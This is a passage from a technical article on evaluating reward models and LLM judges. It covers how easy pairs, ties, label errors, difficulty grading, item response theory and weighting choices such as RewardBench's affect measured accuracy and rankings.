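$$\frac{2.01\times67.6\%+4\times98.2\%}{2.01+4}=88.0\%$$

Easy pairs now make up 67% of the pairs that count, although they are 40% of the pool. The reconstruction ignores ties in the gold labels, which affect 16.1% of similar pairs and may account for the remaining 0.2 points.

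Counting a tie as half right keeps easy pairs at 40% of the mix. Landesberg reports that the judge's accuracy on similar pairs is 55.2% under this scoring, not far above guessing. Adding the easy pairs created by the bad response would raise accuracy by 17 points, to about 72% rather than 88%.

A similar calculation explains most of the rise in recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Suppose the judge never chooses the bad response. Random choice picks it one time in five, which lowers the baseline and gives the judge credit for avoiding it. For recovery to rise this much, a judge that avoided the bad response and otherwise guessed would need to have a recovery of about 58%. This credit is no benefit to anyone who uses the judge to choose among sound responses.

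An evaluator can run this test in reverse on a pool that already contains bad responses, by removing the lowest-rated response to each prompt.

### Scoring responses singly or in pairs

The judge may give many ties because it cannot tell similar responses apart, or because its scale doesn't show the differences it detects. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, GPT-5 either scored the responses separately from 0 to 100 (pointwise) or saw both and chose the better one, with a tie allowed (pairwise).

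| Measure | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Share of pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, ties dropped | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy, ties half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The pairwise judge often detected quality differences that the pointwise scores missed. On 3,662 pairs where the pointwise scores tied but the gold labels did not, the judge was 78.5% accurate. Its accuracy rose with the quality gap, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones.

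This table also includes easy comparisons. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 are controls with a deliberately unhelpful response, and Landesberg warns that they inflate recovery. With two candidates, choosing correctly gains half the quality gap over choosing at random, so pairs with larger gaps count for more. The control pairs can't explain the 40-point difference between the methods, because the judge should get nearly all of them right with either method.

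The control pairs distort accuracy when ties are dropped. They are 7% of the pool, but if the pointwise judge ties none of them, they are 18% of the pairs left after its ties are dropped. If both methods order 98.2% of the control pairs correctly, removing those pairs would lower pointwise accuracy from 75% to about 70% and pairwise accuracy from 81% to about 80%. The easy pairs therefore raise accuracy more for the method with more ties, which makes the two methods look closer than they are.

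Pairwise judging did not help in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every response with every other. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with pointwise scores and 12.3% with pairwise choices. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 79.8% with pointwise scores and 68.6% with pairwise choices. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far from the 21.0% it reached on 5,000 prompts, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better. They are still a good reason to test both methods with the number of candidates the developer will use.

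### Errors in the labels of close pairs

A low score on close pairs may reflect bad labels as well as a bad scorer. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimate how many human ratings it takes to find the better of two translation systems. When the systems differ by one point on a 100-point scale, picking the better one with about 90% accuracy takes at least 10,000 ratings, even if annotators rate every sentence correctly. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at the 2019 WMT contest were less than three points apart.

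This limits how high the measured score can go. If a share $q$ of the labels are correct, a perfect scorer has an expected tau of $2q-1$, or 0.40 when 70% are correct. If labels for the closest SummEval pairs were that unreliable, BERTScore's 0.42 would be as good as anyone could expect. An evaluator with repeated labels can estimate $q$ and correct for it.

Over a whole pool, however, Wei and Jia found that label noise matters little. BERTScore disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of pairs of translation systems, and noise in the human ratings accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of that. Pairs that people find hard to rank are usually hard for metrics too, and when a metric does no better than chance, a wrong label does not change its expected error rate. A metric that always ranked the two systems correctly would still have disagreed with the labels on about 5% of pairs.

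Those averages combine easy and close pairs, so they don't show how noisy the close ones are. They also assume that human ratings are right on average. Wei and Jia recommend publishing the ceiling next to the scores, which would be especially useful for a close-pair test. Deutsch and colleagues suggest focusing future labelling on direct comparisons between similar systems.

### When a wide range is right

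Researchers who evaluate search engines met the same problem earlier. They often compare two rankings of search systems with Kendall's tau, and many treated a tau of 0.9 or more as a sign that the rankings were equivalent and a tau below 0.8 as a sign of a noticeable difference. *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) showed that decisions based on these thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed, because tau also depends on the range of the systems' scores.

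In *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, Ferro (2017) tested whether removing weak systems leads to different conclusions by comparing eight measures of search quality on seven test collections, using a large grid of search systems built from standard components. Removing the weak systems changed the correlations but added little information about how the measures compared with one another. This is a fair argument against removing weak systems routinely, but it may not carry over to reward models, because Ferro compared the measures with each other instead of checking them against human ratings. In the translation data, by contrast, removing two systems widened BLEU's gap to ESIM from 0.02 to 0.12.

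A wide range of quality is the right choice when the scorer will be used on one, for example when it scores a policy early in training or filters scraped data. Deutsch and colleagues also recommend reporting close-pair correlations alongside the standard one.

The choice of range also matters when researchers compare two benchmarks by ranking language models on both. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), which also appeared as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analyses more than 40 benchmarks and finds that overlooked choices of method can significantly change the measured agreement. It proposes standard practices for such comparisons. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), it recommends using at least ten models with a range of abilities, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are in them.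 The persuasion study used fifteen models, some close in ability and some far apart. With fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is still about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero.

This advice conflicts with the close-pair test, because a wide range makes a correlation more stable partly by making the ranking easier. An evaluator with enough models can compute one correlation over all of them and another over only the serious candidates. The second will probably be lower and much less certain.

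The mix of subjects in a benchmark can change how models rank, as can the mix of easy and hard comparisons. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the subject mix and found that rankings shifted, sometimes enough to change which model an evaluator would select.

Easy pairs can even lower a correlation when the ranked items are reward models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), easy pairs in the Chat section of *RewardBench* raised every reward model's accuracy, and all the models scored between 90% and 95%. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from noise, which makes the models hard to rank, and the Chat scores had fairly low correlations with other benchmarks.

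Judges' scores show the same compression. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Their agreement scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. Compression makes such changes in rank more likely, but the paper also points out that MT-Bench measures agreement with preferences and JudgeBench measures correctness, so a judge can be better at one than the other.

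Reporting how agreement changes with the gap between the items compared can avoid dependence on a single range. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) does this for small subsets of large benchmarks. A subset more often ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark when the models are further apart. The paper measures the smallest difference at which this agreement reaches a chosen level, such as 80%. For a reward model, the equivalent is the smallest quality gap at which it orders 80% of pairs correctly. Adding obviously bad responses to the pool would leave that figure largely unchanged.

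## Grading comparisons by difficulty

Sorting pairs into easy and hard requires a rule, and different rules sort the same pairs differently. The Schrödinger's cat pair in RM-Bench is easy for a physicist and hard for many reward models. Two good poems may divide human readers and still get very different scores. Evaluators mostly use six rules:

| Rule | What it measures | Cost | How it misleads |
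|---|---|---|---|
| Gold quality gap | Difference between two gold ratings | A graded rating for every response | A large gap can still fool a scorer |
| Annotator agreement | How often people pick the same response | Several labels per pair | Mixes subtle differences with differences of taste |
| Both responses from one policy | Performance without clues about which model wrote what | Many samples and a way to check them | The policy's mistakes may be obvious |
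| Built-in distractors | Resistance to a known bias, such as one towards length | Rewriting the responses and rechecking the labels | Hard only for scorers with that bias |
| Failure rate across a panel | Share of other models that get the pair wrong | Running the panel | Pairs with wrong labels look hard |
| Item response theory | Difficulty on the same scale as model ability | Results from dozens of models | Assumes that one ability explains all the results |

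### Gold ratings and annotators

The quality gap is the simplest rule, and it doesn't depend on any reward model. It is weakest for pairs with the smallest gaps, whose labels can be expensive as well as noisy, as the deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The recorded gap is also uncertain. If each rating has a standard error of half a point, the gap between two ratings has a standard error of 0.7 points, so many pairs with a recorded gap of one point belong in another stratum.

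Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, use a rule of this kind to test reward models on counselling dialogues. The better response is the counsellor's reply in the source case, which may be real or simulated. A language model writes the worse one, with instructions to include a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client. They keep only pairs with "moderate quality gaps" and discard trivially poor responses. Applying the same rule elsewhere requires a numerical threshold, since people can interpret "moderate" differently. A moderate gap also doesn't remove other clues to which response is better. Here, a scorer could do well by recognising human writing, because a person wrote every better response.

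To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues asked three licensed practitioners to choose between the responses in 200 pairs. The three agreed with the benchmark's label on 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs. They were unanimous on 84%, and the majority agreed with the label on 96%. If these percentages are exact, only one split fits them:

| Practitioners' choices | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agreed with the label | 160 |
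| One disagreed with the label | 32 |
| All three disagreed with the label | 8 |

The 32 split pairs may be hard or a matter of taste. The 8 pairs at the bottom probably have wrong labels. A rule based only on annotator agreement would grade these 8 as easy, although a good reward model would rank the responses in all 8 in the opposite order from their labels.

Agreement among three annotators is also a coarse measure of difficulty. They agree unanimously only 52% of the time when 80% of people would prefer one response, and still agree 25% of the time when people are evenly divided.

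### Two responses from one policy

When both responses come from the same policy, a reward model can't judge them by which model wrote each one. Developers also usually sample from a single policy when they do best-of-n selection. Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, samples 32 responses per prompt from one of four language models. The prompts come from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, and an automatic check marks each response as correct or incorrect.

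The benchmark drops every prompt for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are correct, with exceptions for tests with very few valid options. A prompt with 32 responses is therefore kept if 4 to 28 of them are correct. The upper limit removes prompts that are too easy. The lower limit is meant to remove answers that are right by luck, such as a multiple-choice guess with nonsensical reasoning.

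The lower limit filters out guessing better when there are more options. A policy guessing among ten options gets three or fewer of its 32 answers right on about 60% of prompts, and the rule drops these. With four options, the rule drops only about 3% of prompts. Lucky guesses on the remaining prompts count as correct responses, although their reasoning may be no better than that of the incorrect ones.

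These pairs are hard for reward models on average. ArmoRM, which scored 96.9% on the Chat section of RewardBench, averages 61% here. But the filter measures how often the policy solves the prompt, not how hard its mistakes are to spot. For example, a policy may fail half the time because it leaves its code unfinished, which most scorers would detect.

Sampling from one policy doesn't remove surface clues either. A baseline that scores responses by verbosity gets 31% on the coding pairs, so a scorer that always preferred the less verbose response would get about 69%. Only one of the fifteen reward models and judges compared does better than that.

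### RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard levels

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench's levels from style. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, by default in detail and with Markdown formatting. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. The table shows the level of each of the nine combinations:

| Correct response | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
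|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The accuracy for each level is the average of its three cells. Some later papers describe the levels more narrowly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a hard pair as a concise correct response and a detailed wrong one, which leaves out the cell where both are detailed and only the wrong one has Markdown. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes each level as a single cell, though its examples come from other cells too. *AdaJudge* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) use the original definitions. An evaluator who used one of the narrower descriptions would average different cells, so the results would not be comparable with published ones.

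The levels assume that scorers prefer elaborate responses, which is true of most but not all of them:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

For SOLAR, the "hard" pairs are the easiest. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures how strongly a model favours elaborate responses. Normal accuracy better measures how well the model detects errors.

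But normal pairs aren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351. The strength of the distractor also varies by domain. Wrong responses with Markdown are about twelve times as long as concise correct ones in chat (489 tokens against 40), but only 31% longer in code (658 against 503).

Shortening a response to 40 tokens can make it worse. Land and Bikel ran 114 models on RM-Bench and other benchmarks, and flagged pairs on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with the label. They flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs they analysed, compared with 15% of the easy ones and 13% of the normal ones. In one hard pair, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response labelled correct restates the task in one sentence, while the one labelled wrong contains a working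 program.

If every flagged label were wrong, a perfect reward model would score 85% on the easy chat pairs and 68% on the hard ones. Some of the flagged labels are right, so labeling errors lower scores by less than this, but they still account for part of the apparent difficulty.

### MRMBench's easy and hard sets

MRMBench, the benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*, also has an easy and a hard version, but both use single responses instead of pairs. It tests whether a small classifier, trained on a reward model's internal representations of responses, can predict each response's label. For harmlessness, the source data has four labels, from 0 (harmless) to 3. The easy version merges 1, 2 and 3 into "harmful". The hard version merges only 2 and 3, which leaves three classes.

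Raw accuracies on the easy and hard versions are not comparable, because the easy version has two classes and the hard version has three. If the classes are equally common, guessing scores 50% on the easy version and 33% on the hard one. The reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scores 90.9% on easy harmlessness and 87.3% on hard. Rescaling these scores so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 gives 0.82 and 0.81, so the drop almost disappears. On helpfulness, the same model's raw accuracy is slightly higher on the hard version, at 71.8% against 71.1%.

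The classes also aren't always equally common. On the easy version of the complexity task, five reward models score exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their classifiers almost always predict the more common class. MRMBench's levels measure how finely a model's representations separate grades of quality, but not how well the model would do on close comparisons.

### How label errors imitate difficulty

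Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs, and 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The model agrees with the label when both are right, which happens on $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of pairs, or when both are wrong, which happens on $0.2\times0.2=4\%$. Its measured accuracy is therefore 68%. In another stratum, where 5% of the labels are wrong, the same model would score 77%. An evaluator could mistake this nine-point gap for a difference in difficulty.

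In general, if the true accuracy is $A$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{obs}}=A(1-\varepsilon)+(1-A)\varepsilon$$

Solving for $A$ gives the correction:

$$A=\frac{A_{\text{obs}}-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the example, this is $(0.68-0.20)/0.60=0.80$. Without ties, tau has an even simpler correction, which is to divide the measured value by $1-2\varepsilon$.

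The evaluator still has to estimate $\varepsilon$. If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate, they agree with probability $g=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which gives an error rate of 16% per label. Correcting for this error rate raises the accuracy of its reward models from 72% to about 82%. The correction treats every disagreement as a mistake by one of the labellers. If some disagreements are matters of taste, those pairs have no single right answer, and the 82% has no clear meaning.

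The correction is sensitive to the estimated label error rate $\varepsilon$. With a measured accuracy of 68%, an error rate of 15% gives a true accuracy of 76%, and 25% gives 86%. The correction also multiplies the standard error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are.

When we correct a model's measured accuracy for label errors, the error rate has to come from the same stratum as the accuracy. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy and hard pairs. The model is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones, and 5% of the easy labels and 35% of the hard labels are wrong. Its true accuracy is 80%, but its measured accuracy is 72.5%. Correcting the whole pool with the average error rate of 20% gives 87.5%, while correcting each stratum separately and then averaging gives 80%.

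The assumption of independent errors matters most. If $x$ is the share of pairs on which the label is wrong and the model agrees with it, the true accuracy is $A_{\text{obs}}+\varepsilon-2x$. In the example, $x$ can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, so a measured 68% is compatible with any true accuracy from 48% to 88%, and assuming independence gives 80%.

A reward model trained on labels with the same faults as the test labels will break this assumption. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with the labels on 78% of flagged preference pairs, while other reward models agreed on 38%. They suggest that the model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, but they could not check. If it did, the correction would overestimate its accuracy.

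Relabelling by reward model is risky too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which labels in a preference dataset to flip. People agreed with only 57% of the flipped labels when an earlier Skywork model decided alone, compared with 92% when a filter combined two reward models.

### Choosing pairs that models get wrong

Some developers find hard pairs by running models and keeping the pairs those models get wrong. This is unfair to the models used to select the pairs. Suppose that half the pairs in a pool are easy and half are hard, and that any competent model has a 95% chance of getting an easy pair right and a 65% chance of getting a hard pair right. Three equally good models, whose errors on any given pair are independent, grade the pairs. The table shows the results of three selection rules. The last column assumes that 5% of all the labels in the pool are wrong,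 and the others assume that every label is right.

| Pairs kept | Share of the pool | Graders' accuracy on them | Accuracy of an equally good new model | Share with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader failed (using only one) | 20% | 0% | 69% | 17% |
| At least two of three failed | 14% | 28% | 66% | 24% |
| All three failed | 2% | 0% | 65% | 58% |

A new model of the same quality scores 38 to 69 points higher than the graders on these pairs, because the graders' failures are partly bad luck and selection kept only the unlucky cases.

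For the same reason, the pairs look easier on retest. If the single grader in the top row is a judge that samples its verdicts, it would get about 69% of its own failures right on a second try. A reward model that always gives a response the same score would stay at 0% on these pairs, but a copy retrained with a new random seed could reach 69%. Its developers might mistake this for a large improvement.

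Using more graders makes the selected pairs more reliably hard, but it also raises the share of wrong labels among them, because good models usually disagree with a wrong label. Among the pairs that all three graders get wrong, more than half are mislabeled, compared with 5% of the whole pool.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language tests by removing examples that were easy for one model, then tested 18 pretrained models. Scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, especially when the filter was a strong model. Agreement between annotators was low on the remaining examples.

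Pairs that one model fails also may not be hard for other models. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can find errors in the steps of medical reasoning. One of its four rules for a hard subset was that GPT-4o-mini had answered the original question wrongly in all eight attempts. On average, nine other models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset, and one did not score lower at all, probably because answering a medical question and finding an error in someone else's reasoning are different skills.

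*VL-RewardBench* (2024), which covers questions about images, argues against choosing pairs that the best current models get wrong, because such pairs soon become obsolete and may only reflect one model's quirks. It instead keeps pairs that several small models all get wrong. *Agent-RewardBench* uses three small models to grade pairs as easy, medium or hard, then checks the grades on other models. Those models did worse on the harder grades, so the grades reflect more than chance errors by the three grading models. The benchmark mostly keeps medium pairs.

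Selecting pairs by one model's own results makes more sense for training than for testing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, sampled eight judgments per pair from the judge they were training and kept the pairs it got right two to six times. If they had scored the judge on those same judgments of the kept pairs, its accuracy would have been between 25% and 75% however good it was.

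### Item response theory

A failure rate depends on the panel as well as the pair, since a weak panel makes every pair look hard. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the two by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every pair together. The simplest version is the Rasch model. It makes the probability that model $i$ gets pair $j$ right depend on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the pair's difficulty $b_j$:

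$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the model and the pair as opponents. It has two weaknesses for comparing responses. It lets a weak model's accuracy fall to zero, although guessing gives 50%, and it assumes that all pairs separate strong models from weak ones equally well. The four-parameter version, which Land and Bikel use, drops both restrictions:

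$$P_{ij}=c_j+(d_j-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the discrimination, which controls how sharply accuracy changes with ability. The floor $c_j$ is the accuracy of a very weak model, normally 0.5 for pairs, and the ceiling $d_j$ is the accuracy of an arbitrarily strong one, normally 1. Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the observed results most probable. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when model $i$ gets pair $j$ right and 0 otherwise, this maximises

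$$\sum_{i,j}\left[y_{ij}\ln P_{ij}+(1-y_{ij})\ln(1-P_{ij})\right]$$

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, so the scale needs a fixed point. Land and Bikel keep the average ability close to 0 and its standard deviation close to 1.

For three pairs with difficulty 0 and a floor of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Pair | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
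| Low discrimination ($a=1$, $d=1$) | 63% | 75% | 87% |
| High discrimination ($a=3$, $d=1$) | 52% | 75% | 98% |
| Wrong label ($a=3$, $d=0$) | 48% | 25% | 2% |

The pair with the wrong label would be the hardest of the three by average failure rate, but better models do worse on it, which reveals the problem. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and flagged the item if the ceiling of 0 fit better. They flagged 874 of 19,164 items. According to GPT-5.4, which they used as a reference, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

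The method can't distinguish a wrong label from a question that misleads strong models. Land and Bikel flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test whose expert-written answers they treated as correct. Weaker models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as a list for people to review.

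Item response theory also needs many models. With a panel of 114 models, 98% of the clear-cut cases among the 100 items that Land and Bikel's method ranked most suspicious had wrong labels. This fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. The full panel produced about 2.4 million judgments. Only six of the 114 models were reward models, so the difficulty estimates mostly reflect what is hard for judges.

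The formula also assumes local independence, meaning that results are independent once the model's quality and the item's parameters are known (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026). RM-Bench breaks this assumption because its nine comparisons per prompt reuse the same six responses.

The fitted values also show which pairs are informative. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, a pair's information about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to get the pair right or wrong. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models and kept the most informative 10% of the items. In three subject areas, this subset ranked the models almost the same way as the full set (Spearman's rho of at least 0.95). But different pairs are informative for weak and strong models, so a subset chosen today may be too easy for next year's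 models.

### Grading pairs without the model under test

The following procedure combines the rules and keeps the scores of the model under test out of the grading.

1. Record what is known about each pair without running any scorer, such as the quality gap, which policies wrote the responses, and how they differ in length and formatting. Write down the rule for each stratum before seeing any scores.
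2. Collect at least three labels per pair from people who can't see the existing label. Set aside pairs whose label the majority rejects, and keep pairs that divide the annotators in a group of their own.
3. Choose a panel of scorers that excludes every model in the comparison and its close relatives, meaning models with the same base model, training data or developer. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) does this for language models. It estimates difficulties from models outside the target's family, then fits only the target's ability.
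4. Grade the pairs with half of the panel, and use the other half to check that accuracy falls from the easy stratum to the hard one. Failure rates are enough for a small panel. Item response theory is worth trying with about 30 models or more.
5. Have people recheck a random sample of labels from every stratum, and use it to estimate each stratum's error rate. Correcting only the pairs that the panel failed would remove the wrong labels that lower scores and leave those that raise them.
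6. Fix the grades, and only then score the models under test. If a later candidate is related to a panel member, remove that member, regrade the pairs, and recompute the results of all the models on the new grades.

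## Building a stratified pool and reporting the result

An evaluator who has graded pairs by difficulty can separately choose how many pairs to test at each level and how much each level counts in the final score. Many benchmarks average over all their items, so the number of items of each kind also sets that kind's weight. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) writes out the arithmetic for a benchmark of AI agents with 80 coding, 50 office, 60 security and 70 web tasks. A plain average over all 260 tasks gives coding 31% of the weight. A smaller version has ten tasks of each kind, so coding gets 25%.

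### Choosing the target mix

The intended use determines the target mix of easy and hard pairs. For best-of-n selection, the evaluator takes prompts like those users send, samples n responses to each from the policy, and grades the difficulty of the resulting pairs by the same rule used for the pool. The shares of easy and hard pairs in this sample are the target mix.

A rough estimate of the share of easy pairs is enough. If 120 of 200 independent pairs are easy, the share is 60%, give or take 7 points. For a reward model that is 30 points more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones, a 7-point error in the share changes the overall score by only about 2 points.

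The target mix of easy and hard pairs changes during reinforcement learning, because an improving policy stops producing broken responses and the easy pairs disappear. The evaluator can set one mix for early training and another for late training, and report a score for each.

### Setting the quotas

A quota is the number of pairs the pool takes from one stratum. It doesn't have to match the target mix, because weights can restore the mix afterwards. If stratum $k$ has weight $w_k$, accuracy $A_k$ and $n_k$ independent pairs, the standard error of the weighted accuracy is

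$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,A_k(1-A_k)}{n_k}}$$

Suppose 80% of the pairs in the intended use are easy, and a reward model orders 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard pairs correctly. Its weighted accuracy is 89%. With 400 pairs to spend, the evaluator could copy the target mix or split the pairs evenly:

| Quotas | 95% margin, weighted accuracy | 95% margin, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 320 easy, 80 hard | ±2.8 points | ±10.5 points |
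| 200 easy, 200 hard | ±2.8 points | ±6.6 points |

The even split measures the hard stratum much better and the overall score no worse. But the evaluator must then apply the weights, since a plain average over the 400 pairs would give 80%.

Each stratum should also have the same mix of subjects. If most of the hard pairs are about code, the reward model may score low on them only because it is bad at code. Three difficulty levels and four subjects make twelve cells, and with 100 pairs in a cell, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Few evaluators will have enough pairs to report every cell, but they can still keep the subjects balanced.

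Measuring recovery requires keeping all of a prompt's responses together, so the quotas have to be filled by choosing prompts instead of single pairs. One way is to generate more prompts than the pool needs, count the easy and hard pairs each supplies, and draw prompts at random from each type until the totals are close to the quotas.

### How many prompts and responses

More responses per prompt give more pairs, but the pairs overlap. For a scorer that guesses, the variance of accuracy on one prompt with $n$ responses is $(2n+5)/(18n(n-1))$. Real scorers are also better on some prompts than on others. If this variation has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error over $m$ prompts is roughly

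$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left[\frac{2n+5}{18n(n-1)}+0.15^2\right]}$$

for a scorer not far above chance. With a budget of 1,600 gold ratings, this gives:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 800 | ±3.6 points |
| 4 | 400 | 2,400 | ±2.8 points |
| 8 | 200 | 5,600 | ±2.9 points |
| 16 | 100 | 12,000 | ±3.5 points |

For the same total number of responses, collecting sixteen per prompt instead of two produces fifteen times as many pairs but almost the same precision. The best number per prompt depends on how much accuracy varies between prompts, which a small pilot can show. For best-of-n selection, it makes sense to use about as many responses per prompt as the developer will sample. Pools with several responses per prompt also tend to predict downstream performance better.

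### Choosing the weights

The evaluator reports the accuracy in each stratum, along with its number of pairs and prompts, so that readers can work out the score for any other mix. Combining the strata into a single score requires weights, and there are three common choices.

If the strata are weighted to match the intended use, the overall score estimates the share of pairs that the reward model will order correctly in that use. This is the right number for a developer choosing a reward model for one product. It is less helpful to anyone else, and it goes out of date when the policy changes.

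Equal weights suit a public benchmark whose readers have many different uses. They are easy to compute and stay the same from year to year, but the overall score depends on how the designer divides the pairs into strata. A model that scores 90% on easy pairs and 60% on hard pairs averages 75%. If the designer splits the easy pairs into two strata and the model scores 90% on both, its average rises to 80%.

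Worst-stratum reporting gives a reward model's lowest stratum score instead of its average. The argument for it is that optimisation can find weaknesses that an average can hide. In Malik and colleagues' leaderboard table, QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks eighth of 21 models by average score, with 76.7%, but scores only 37.2% on prompts with precise instructions, where guessing gives 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks fourteenth by average, with 75.4%, but ties for fourth by weakest domain, with 54.4%. A developer who needs a policy to obey formatting rules would have good reason to prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

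However, the lowest score is noisy. The precise-instructions domain has only 160 prompts, so its 54.4% score has a margin of error of nearly ±8 points. Reporting the minimum also makes a reward model look weaker than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 75% in each of six strata, and each stratum has 100 independent pairs, its lowest measured score will average about 69.5%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by naming the critical stratum in advance, or reduce it by reporting a low quantile across many strata.

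*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, gives harder checks more weight. Each check's weight is its failure rate among the tested agents plus 0.1. If an agent passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest one, its score can fall from 0.875 to about 0.53. This weighting helps separate strong agents, but it would be risky for reward models because good models usually fail pairs with wrong labels, so those pairs would get some of the largest weights.

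### The weights behind RewardBench's headline score

*RewardBench* publishes its weighting rules, but readers can't tell from the overall score alone how much those rules affect it. The score averages five sections and gives Prior Sets, which contains test data from older preference datasets, half the weight of each of the others.

| Section | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Weight in the headline |
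|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 2% | 22% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 2% | 22% |
| Safety | 740 | 4% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 7% | 22% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | 85% | 11% |

Some weighting like this was needed because a plain average over pairs would mostly measure performance on the old datasets in Prior Sets. The benchmark's designers halved the weight of that section because of noise and poorly defined tasks. Pairs are also weighted within sections. In Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs, and in Prior Sets, a dataset with 221 pairs counts as much as one with 9,000.

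These choices affect the ranking. Mistral-RM-for-RAFT scores 78.7% overall and stablelm-2-12b-chat scores 77.4%, but stablelm gets only 48.4% on Prior Sets. Without Prior Sets, stablelm leads with 81.0% to Mistral-RM-for-RAFT's 79.2%.

Missing results cause a similar problem. Prometheus-8x7b-v2.0 has no score for Prior Sets, so its headline score of 75.3% is the average of the other four sections. It therefore ranks above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, whose headline score of 74.8% includes a weak 55.5% on Prior Sets. On the four sections that both models completed, Nous-Hermes averages 77.2%.

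More recent papers don't always use the original weights. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves out Prior Sets and averages the other four sections equally. ArmoRM's headline score is therefore 90.4% there, compared with 89.0% in the original paper. Dropping Prior Sets adds 1.8 points, and a slightly lower Safety score subtracts 0.4.

Two other models in the comparison by Chen and colleagues show how all this can decide a close contest:

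| Way of combining the four sections | RubricRM-Qwen3-8B | JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82.7% | 82.2% |
| Weights by number of pairs | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Worst section (Chat Hard) | 76.2% | 60.5% |

Weighting each section by its number of pairs helps JudgeLRM because Reasoning, the section where it does best relative to RubricRM, contains 48% of the pairs in the four sections. All three results are correct, but a developer who reads only one could easily pick the less suitable model.

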